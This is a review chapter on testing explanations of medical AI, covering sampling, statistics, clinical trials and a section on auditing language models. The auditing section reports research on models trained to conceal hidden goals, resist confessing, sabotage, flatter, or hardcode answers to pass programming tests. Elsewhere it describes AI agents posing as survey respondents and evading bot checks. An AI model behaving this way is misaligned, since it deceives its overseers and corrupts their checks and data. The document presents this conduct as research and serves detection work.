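Both teams recruited by email, through hospitals, medical schools and colleagues. Prinster and colleagues offered a $10 gift card, and Gaube and colleagues a raffle entry. Doctors who answer such an email are probably more interested in AI than those who don't, which could affect the results. In Gaube and colleagues' data, physicians who said they knew more about AI were more accurate, and those with a more positive attitude to it rated the advice more highly. Prinster and colleagues' sample was also young, as three quarters were residents (doctors still in specialist training).

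Random assignment keeps the comparison between explanations fair among doctors who volunteer, but the effect may be larger or smaller among colleagues who don't. When invitations pass through mailing lists, researchers can't calculate what share of doctors responded. A better approach is to invite every doctor in a department, run the experiment during paid working hours, and compare the age, experience and previous AI use of those who take part with those of doctors who decline.

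Professionals can be inattentive participants too. Prinster and colleagues excluded 54 of 274 physicians (20%) for failing attention checks. In *Explanation Navigator (2026)*, an online experiment, only 4 of 320 paid workers failed. The two studies used different checks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

Most samples also come from a few rich countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found that 99 of 206 user studies did not report where their participants lived. Of the other 107, 87 sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, where about 12% of the world's population lives. Only 13 of the 206 papers acknowledged that culture might affect how people respond to explanations.

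They expected a difference because, in several psychology experiments, Americans mostly explained behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social roles and circumstances. Many AI explanations follow the first pattern, as in "The system thinks your level matches this exercise." An explanation of the second kind might be "For most users at your level, this exercise was a good match." None of the 206 studies had compared the two styles, so nobody knew whether the difference mattered. It seems more likely to matter for written explanations than for boxes on a radiograph.

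Peters and Carman also found that 75 of the 107 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general, and that these papers had not sampled significantly more countries than the rest. The count is strict, because a single sentence such as "users prefer short explanations" put a paper in the general category, while "users preferred" did not. Some of the 75 may therefore have been included only because they used the present tense. Peters and Carman's suggestion that papers briefly state which people the results should apply to, and why, is still sensible.

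### Bots and chatbot answers in online samples

Some online workers paste survey questions into a chatbot, and others could let an AI agent complete the whole survey. Either would weaken an experiment on whether explanations help people. If 10% of the answers in every group come from an AI that ignores the explanations, a true effect of 10 points shrinks to 9, and the experiment needs about 23% more participants to detect it. At 40%, the effect shrinks to 6 points, and the experiment needs almost three times as many participants as it would with no AI answers.

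The risk that participants will use a language model to answer depends heavily on the recruitment platform. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of doing so, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The 8% is only four people, but the gap is far too large to be chance. These results also cast doubt on some older findings about explanations, although this problem doesn't affect those from before chatbots became common. Of the 206 studies in Peters and Carman's cultural review, 60 recruited on Mechanical Turk and 19 on Prolific.

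Estimates of how many online survey responses come from fully automated AI agents differ. A 2026 preprint by Gordon and colleagues, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 12 platforms. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics (2026)*, the preprint found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses overall, but about 16% of those on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in the answer. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless humans can also fail such tests, and people are probably more careful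 when watched in person than at home, so the share of actual agents may be well below the online failure rates.

Surveys need more than one check to detect AI agents posing as participants. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all, and Cloudflare's commercial bot detector caught none. Written answers separated agents from humans best. Agents built from free models cost nothing to run apart from electricity. The researchers ran the agents in early 2026 and had not trained them to evade detection, so newer or specially trained agents may be harder to catch.

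Xu and Malkin found that the most useful sign of chatbot use was participants copying text from the survey and pasting in text from elsewhere. On Mechanical Turk, it also helped to ask participants whether they had used AI, with a promise that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Simple open questions also gave clues. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected chatbot users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". Fast completion was not a useful sign, because suspected users took longer than everyone else. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use but left many useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

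Experiments on explanations often ask people to look at a picture and click on a diagnosis, so researchers have no written answers to check for pasted text. Researchers can get some by adding one or two open questions, such as "What made you disagree with the AI?" They should set the rules for excluding participants before looking at the results and apply them without knowing which group each participant was in.

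### How many readers and how many cases

Researchers seldom say why they chose their number of participants. Peters and Carman found no justification in 88% of the 220 studies they reviewed, and the studies that gave one tended to be larger. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found an average of 34.5 participants per study. Twenty-one purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and only six of those mentioned this as a limitation.

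Small samples can produce statistically significant results, but these are fragile. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study, 20 physicians each predicted whether treatment would control the disease in ten lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's output and SHAP scores. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% (p = 0.043), a gain of about 16 correct answers out of 200, or less than one per physician.

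Counting answers instead of people makes a study look larger than it is. Suppose that 101 radiologists each read 20 cases, as in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. This gives 2,020 answers, but a skilled radiologist will tend to be right repeatedly, so each further answer from the same person adds less information. The design effect measures the loss. If answers by the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumption here, then

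design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 2,020 answers are worth about 2,020 / 2.9 ≈ 700 independent ones, or 174 in each of four equal groups. Near 70% accuracy, the smallest difference between two groups that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 174) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level (1.96) with 80% power (0.84). Most of the effects of explanations reported so far are smaller than 14 points.

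| Design, with four groups | Independent answers per group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 101 readers, 20 cases each | 174 | 14 points |
| 101 readers, 40 cases each | 206 | 13 points |
| 202 readers, 20 cases each | 348 | 10 points |
| 101 readers, 20 cases, ignoring the correlation | 505 | 8 points |

Doubling the number of readers helps far more than doubling the number of cases each one reads. The correlation in readers' answers also matters a great deal, so researchers should estimate it from a pilot. Spitzer and colleagues' published interval implies that they could detect a difference of about 10 points, perhaps because this correlation was below 0.1 in their study.

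Researchers also have to decide how large a difference they want to detect. *Explanation Navigator* based its target of 318 participants on a "medium" effect, a conventional value that is not based on the task. A better starting point is the smallest improvement that would justify using the explanation.

### Why the cases count as a sample too

The design effect above accounts for repeated readers but not for repeated cases. If all groups read the same 20 cases, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out between groups. But an explanation may help a lot on some cases and not at all on others, so a different set of 20 could give a different average benefit. If the benefit varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, using 20 cases leaves a standard error of 10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points, however many readers take part, and using eight leaves 3.5 points.

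Prinster and colleagues' results for each case show how much the choice of cases matters. When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over example images ranged from −2 points for one pneumonia to +18 for a rib fracture. Without the rib fracture and a hiatus hernia, the overall advantage falls from 7.5 points to 3.7. Treating the eight cases as the sample gives an average gain of 7.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. The interval excludes zero, but the estimate is much less precise than one would expect from 1,735 diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues used cases from the same earlier experiment, so the two studies together cover only a handful of radiographs.

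A mixed-effects model can handle readers and cases together. For reader i and case j, it might be

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × explanation + reader_i + case_j + (extra benefit)_j × explanation

Here explanation is 1 if the reader saw one and 0 otherwise, and b is its average effect. The reader term accounts for differences in skill between readers, and the case term accounts for differences in difficulty between cases. The last term lets the explanation's effect vary from case to case. The model treats these terms as random draws from wider populations of readers and cases, so the margin of error for b includes the uncertainty in generalizing to new doctors and patients.

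Gaube and colleagues included the reader and case terms and estimated variances of 0.60 for readers and 1.10 for cases, so results varied more between radiographs than between physicians. Readers accounted for about 12% of the total variation on the log-odds scale, which suggests that the assumed correlation of 0.1 is realistic. But the published model had no term for an extra benefit on particular cases, so its margins of error may be too narrow for claims about other radiographs. Six cases would be too few to estimate that term well.

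### Comparing groups and claiming no effect

Gaube and colleagues' title says that physicians who are not radiologists benefit from explanations, and the abstract contrasts them with radiologists. The evidence is a significant gain for non-radiologists (5.7 points) and a non-significant gain for radiologists (3.4 points), which doesn't show that the gains differ. Working back from the two p-values gives a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 9 points for the 2.3-point difference, so the non-radiologists may have gained more than the radiologists, less, or the same amount.

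The right way to check whether the effect of the explanation depends on the group is to test for an interaction. Prinster and colleagues ran such a test for expertise and confidence. Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. If the participants divide equally into two groups, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' effects is twice that for the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself.

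Researchers make a similar mistake when they take a non-significant result to mean that an explanation "had no effect". For radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the interval runs from about −1 to 8 points, so the arrows might have been useless or very helpful. To support a claim of no effect, researchers should first choose a margin, such as 3 points, below which a difference wouldn't matter in practice. An equivalence test then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −3 and +3. With 20 cases per reader and the same assumptions as before, this would take about 580 readers in each group, even if the true effect were exactly zero. Few clinical experiments could recruit that many, although within-person designs need fewer people, so most researchers should report the range of effects they can't rule out.

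Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. It matters because experiments on explanations measure many outcomes, and with 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Readers can use the plan to see which test the researchers chose in advance and whether they stopped recruiting when the results looked good.

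Both radiograph experiments were preregistered. Prinster and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests, which raised the p-value of one result on perceived usefulness from 0.04 to 0.24. Gaube and colleagues had planned for 128 physicians in each specialty group and reported that they fell short, so readers have reason to be cautious about small effects. But preregistration can't fix a weak design. Gaube and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure over-reliance because none of the advice was wrong.

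## Testing whether explanations expose a faulty model

Even a good model is sometimes wrong, but a faulty model keeps making the same kind of mistake because of something it learned in training, such as treating surgical ink as a sign of cancer. A doctor who catches one mistake protects one patient, while someone who finds the fault can have the model repaired or withdrawn. To test whether explanations help people find faults, researchers plant one in a model, show explanations to some people, and count how many find the fault or avoid its harm.

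Researchers should include sound models as well as faulty ones, as in tests of trust. If an explanation raises the rejection rate equally for both, it has made people more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart.

### A biased model for hospital patients

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known clinical test of this kind in *JAMA* in December 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest radiographs. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to Physician's Weekly, two cases came without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The Hospitalist reports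 that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

One biased model, described by CLP Magazine, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the radiographs. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. The changes from that baseline, as Healthcare Dive gives them, were:

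| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models."

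The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the recovery is about −3 to 7 points, based on a rough calculation that counts one answer per case. The heat maps could therefore have been useless or have undone more than half of the damage. They almost certainly didn't undo all of it, although a full recovery was possible, since clinicians who ignored the biased model would be expected to score close to 73%.

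Another possibility is that the heat maps did not show the fault clearly. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who saw a bright patch over the bones had to work out that the model was responding to bone density, that low density indicated old age, and that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that researchers need better tools for explaining a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand. A written warning that the model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80 would be much clearer, but a developer could write it only after finding the fault.

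Clinicians may also have lacked practice with heat maps. A bias of this sort shows up as a pattern across patients, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions. The experiment compared heat maps with no heat maps, so it can't show whether the explanations were bad or the clinicians were inexperienced at reading them. Adding one group trained to read heat maps and another given a written description of the fault would distinguish the two. Asking all the clinicians whether they thought something was wrong with the model would also help, because the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, and a clinician can notice a fault and still get the diagnosis wrong.

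### Cues that the tester doesn't suspect

In many published demonstrations of heat maps exposing a fault, the researchers already suspected the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the tester doesn't suspect it.

The researchers trained networks to sort children's hand radiographs into five stages of bone development. For some networks, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty stage, so the tag alone identified the stage. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They did the same with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. To confirm each fault, they added the cue (the tag, stripes or blur) to clean images that the network had placed in other categories. They called a network faulty only if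 this moved more than 85% of the images into the category linked to the cue, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

The researchers then scored how similar each heat map looked to an ideal one, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For the faulty bone network, the ideal heat map would mark only the tag. On images with the tag, the four heat map methods scored 0.65 to 0.81, so a tester who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps failed to reveal that fault even to someone looking for it.

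The heat maps also gave false alarms, marking the tag fairly strongly even when the network was ignoring it. On the same tagged images, heat maps of the sound network scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map for the faulty network.

A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses differences between faulty and sound models to argue that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. This is a fair point about the information in the explanations, but a hospital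 that buys a faulty model seldom has a sound copy to compare it with.

Two other kinds of explanation also depended on the tester's suspicions. Concept testing, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the tester chooses, revealed the tag only if the tester thought to test for tags. Ranking the training images by their influence on an output worked only if the tester started from an image with a tag.

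Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
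|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept tests rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, which is right if "effective" means getting people to reject the model. But heat maps and concept tests lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound one, so they seem to have raised some justified doubt. Influential training images lowered both ratings, which suggests that they made people suspicious in general. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many people found the cue.

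### Auditing games

A language model's fault may be a habit or a hidden goal rather than reliance on part of an image. Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find such faults. One team trains a model to have a particular behaviour and conceal it. The auditors, who aren't told what the behaviour is, investigate the model and report what they think the behaviour is. The researchers score a tool by comparing how often auditors succeed with and without it.

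In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a model whose hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) into features that people can try to label. The exercise showed that people can find a hidden goal, but four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

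AI agents can play as often as researchers like, because each run starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on other games.

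### Asking questions or looking inside

Later benchmarks with more models have been less favourable to tools that read a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four versions, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

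The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Help for the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
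| Target's answer starts with set words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by questioning the target model. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than chat. Much of their benefit therefore came from the helper model's varied prompts. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat rarely exposed this, but when the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the target. None of the tools that used the target's internals helped expose the behaviour.

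Those tools did raise the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 points.

A tool can also provide a good clue that the auditor fails to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditors kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It resembles the gap between the information in an explanation and what people gain from it.

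In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) investigated when examining a model's internals adds something that questioning it can't. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their true rule and others to give a false one, and didn't train the rest to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output or the model's own explanation, and tried to predict its other decisions.

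When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that read their internals. When they gave false explanations or none, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These were gradient methods, a form of feature attribution that estimates how much each fact affects the output. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods did not reliably help. The researchers suggest that these methods mostly show what the model's input is about, while gradients track what affects its decision.

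### What AI auditors can't tell us about human ones

An AI auditor can also examine clinical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, audited every model three times, using only the audited model's predictions. It did not know that any flaws had been planted.

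It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The flaws were large. In the subgroup copies, for example, a patient with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of 27%. A script written by the researchers, who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24.

The auditor also reported many other problems, including about 11 per run that could be checked. Of these, 60% failed a check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small jumps in risk, and 15% of all checkable problems described something that wasn't in the model. A hospital would therefore need someone to sort through the list. The experiment doesn't show whether a clinician given such a list would pick out the serious flaw, dismiss the whole list, or reject a sound model because of it.

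AI auditors are also imperfect substitutes for people when comparing tools. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their agents struggled in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, and that this limits conclusions about which tools would help human auditors. A heat map that a radiologist grasps at a glance may be of little use to an agent that works mainly with text, and an agent can read thousands of feature labels that would exhaust a person. Results also depend on the agent's ability, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help using their tools.

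Some of the agents' failures resemble over-reliance in people. In *AuditBench*, auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and they missed behaviours that chat usually revealed. Only an experiment with people can show whether they would do the same.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person auditing models with an AI agent identified all three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to show how much the agent contributed.

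### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A tool that finds planted faults may miss faults that arise on their own. In *AuditBench*, the researchers planted each behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples or documents, which can leave obvious traces in the model's activations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily tools can find a planted habit in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in small language models: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed each habit about equally often. Tools that read the models' activations still found the habits much more easily in some models than in others. A more realistic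 method, which mixed the habit into the model's original training data, often made it harder to find, and habits picked up from another model's answers were generally much harder still. A tool's score can therefore depend as much on how researchers planted the fault as on the tool.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. The researchers searched thousands of a model's responses for such behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, although all three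 had helped in earlier auditing games.

The researchers think planted behaviours are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model has a hidden fixation on submarines planted in it, a tool may detect submarines while the model is discussing gardening. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. The study covered only behaviours whose cause researchers could confirm by editing the prompt. Tools that read a model's internals might be more useful when this check isn't possible, but it is also hard to know whether they are right in those cases.

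Medical images raise a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a real model for hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. A scanner can affect the whole picture slightly, so this fault is probably closer to the blurred background, which heat maps failed to reveal, than to the pasted hospital tag, which is small and easy to see. Researchers can make their tests more realistic by recreating faults already found in real models, and by including some that leave no visible mark.

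## Moving from test cases to real patients

Clinicians who judge test cases usually have a quiet room, a complete record and one patient to think about. On a ward, alarms interrupt them, results arrive late and colleagues have already started treatment. An explanation that helps with a test case may go unread on a ward. Few researchers have checked whether this happens. Of the 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, only two took place in real clinical settings.

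### Five stages of testing

A hospital can approach real care in steps, starting with silent running. The software receives live data on current patients, but the staff treating them never see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Silent running shows whether the model works on the hospital's own patients, whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would get. It also shows how often the predictions are right, which researchers need to know to weight the effects an explanation has when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. It can't show whether explanations help, because the staff don't see them.

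The next stage is simulation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors entered a mock intensive care unit, examined a mannequin and reviewed the data of six imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experimenter playing the nurse then asked how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Some of the AI's advice was unsafe, but the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations in those cases, according to Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also used six scenarios, and physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's advice. Simulation is the best stage for testing over-reliance, because researchers can't ethically give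 dangerous advice about real patients.

In a small live study, a few clinicians use the system in real care under close supervision. Researchers record whether the clinicians open the explanations, how long they spend on them, when they override the advice and what goes wrong. The study is too small to measure benefits to patients, but it can show that a larger trial would be pointless. If physicians ignore a prediction, for example, explaining it is unlikely to help their patients. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses.

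A randomised trial can then show whether the system, or one part of it, changes decisions or patients' health. Researchers assign the versions at random, so apart from the version they get, the groups should differ only by chance.

Monitoring continues after launch because both the model's accuracy and the way people use it can change. In a qualitative study, Rahman (2026) found that explanations are critical for clinicians' initial trust in a tool but matter less as clinicians become familiar with it. A benefit measured in the first month may therefore fade. Accuracy also becomes harder to judge once staff act on the model's warnings, because when they prevent an emergency, the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital could keep measuring the effect of explanations by hiding them in a small random share of cases.

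Putting a system into use doesn't by itself test its explanations. In December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in China began using a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a separate study of what the explanations added, in which eight clinicians worked from the records of forty patients.

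### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

As in experiments on test cases, researchers can attribute an effect to the explanation only if nothing else differs from the prediction-only group. In live care, both groups need the same alert threshold, equally prominent alerts at the same moment, and the same training except in how to read the explanation. Researchers should also analyze every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the clinician never opened the explanation. Otherwise, differences between clinicians who open explanations and those who don't, such as curiosity or time pressure, could bias the comparison.

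The simplest method is to randomise patients, so that the software shows an explanation for some and only the prediction for others. But the same doctor then treats patients in both groups, and may use what they learned from the explanations on patients in the prediction-only group. For example, a doctor who learns from heat maps that a model reacts to surgical ink will look out for ink on every patient. The prediction-only group then improves too, so the trial underestimates the benefit of the explanations.

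Randomising clinicians prevents this, but colleagues talk to each other, and several clinicians may treat the same patient during one stay. Randomising whole wards separates the groups better, but patients on one ward share staff and routines, so each additional patient adds less information, just as additional answers from one reader do.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that clinicians make the right decision for 80% of patients when they see only the prediction. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, a trial that randomises patients needs

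patients per group = 2 × 2.8² × 0.8 × 0.2 / (difference)²

| What the trial has to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| A 10-point effect of the whole system | 250 |
| A 3-point effect of the explanation | 2,800 |
| The same, if half of the benefit carries over to the other group | 11,200 |
| The same without carry-over, randomising wards of 100 patients each | 8,300 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.02 between patients on the same ward, which gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. If clinicians carry over a share c of the benefit, the trial needs 1 / (1 − c)² times as many patients, so in this example randomising by ward is worthwhile only if they would carry over more than about 42%. Randomising by ward would also take 83 wards per group, more than most hospitals have.

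Each ward can serve as its own comparison if all wards start with predictions alone and each adds explanations at a randomly chosen date. No ward switches back, so clinicians never have to forget what they have learned. But researchers have to allow for other changes over time, such as a winter rise in infections.

One reason companies and hospitals test whole systems may be that this takes fewer patients. A developer who expects a 10-point gain from a product needs a few hundred patients to show it, but more than ten times as many to find out whether the explanation contributed 3 of those points.

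### Low blood oxygen during surgery

In 2018, Scott Lundberg, one of the two inventors of SHAP, and colleagues published an early and influential study of a system called Prescience, but they did not test it in a live trial. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a review, describes how Prescience uses standard operating-room sensors to predict the risk of hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) in real time and shows which factors are raising the risk. The researchers trained it on records of more than 50,000 operations to predict the risk five minutes ahead.

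Five anaesthetists watched replayed data from past operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia. They predicted it better with Prescience's help than without it. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that if anaesthetists normally anticipate 15% of episodes, they would anticipate 30% with the system.

Nobody saw the risk score without its explanation, so the score alone could have produced the whole improvement. The cases were also replayed from recordings, so the anaesthetists could not examine the patient or adjust the ventilator, and had no surgeon distracting them. The recorded outcomes depended on what the original anaesthetist did. If that person anticipated hypoxaemia and prevented it, the recording shows none, and a participant who correctly judged the risk to be high is scored as less accurate. Predicting an episode is useful only if it leads someone to prevent it, which a recording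 can't show.

The same review describes a randomised trial by Wijnberge and colleagues that did measure prevention. It tested a machine-learning system that warns of low blood pressure during surgery. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the system, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. This is much stronger evidence than a replay can give, but the trial tested the warning system as a whole. A similar trial of Prescience would have shown whether the product worked, but not whether its explanations helped.

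Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia research, but that hospitals have adopted few of the prediction models at the bedside. They list the lack of evidence from prospective trials among the field's critical gaps.

### Treatment advice in intensive care

Advice about treatment is harder to evaluate than a prediction or a diagnosis, because often nobody knows which treatment is best. Two studies from 2023 tested explanations of the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. It sorts patients with similar measurements into 750 groups. For each group, it uses past records to estimate which combination of fluid and vasopressor doses would give the best chance of survival, and recommends that combination.

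Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed patient records to 86 intensive care doctors, who chose doses for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients from a pool of 24. They saw only the record for some patients, and for the rest they also saw either what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of five features as an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different kinds of help, so the researchers could measure how far each kind shifted the dose.

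| Help | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed a shift of 85 ml per hour to "explainable AI". Differences in either direction counted as a shift, so part of every figure is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. That would explain why the 70 ml shift among doctors who saw other doctors' doses was not significant.

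Like the weight of advice, this measure can't show whether the prescriptions got better. An explanation that made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less could have left the average shift unchanged.

Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Trainees rated usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97.

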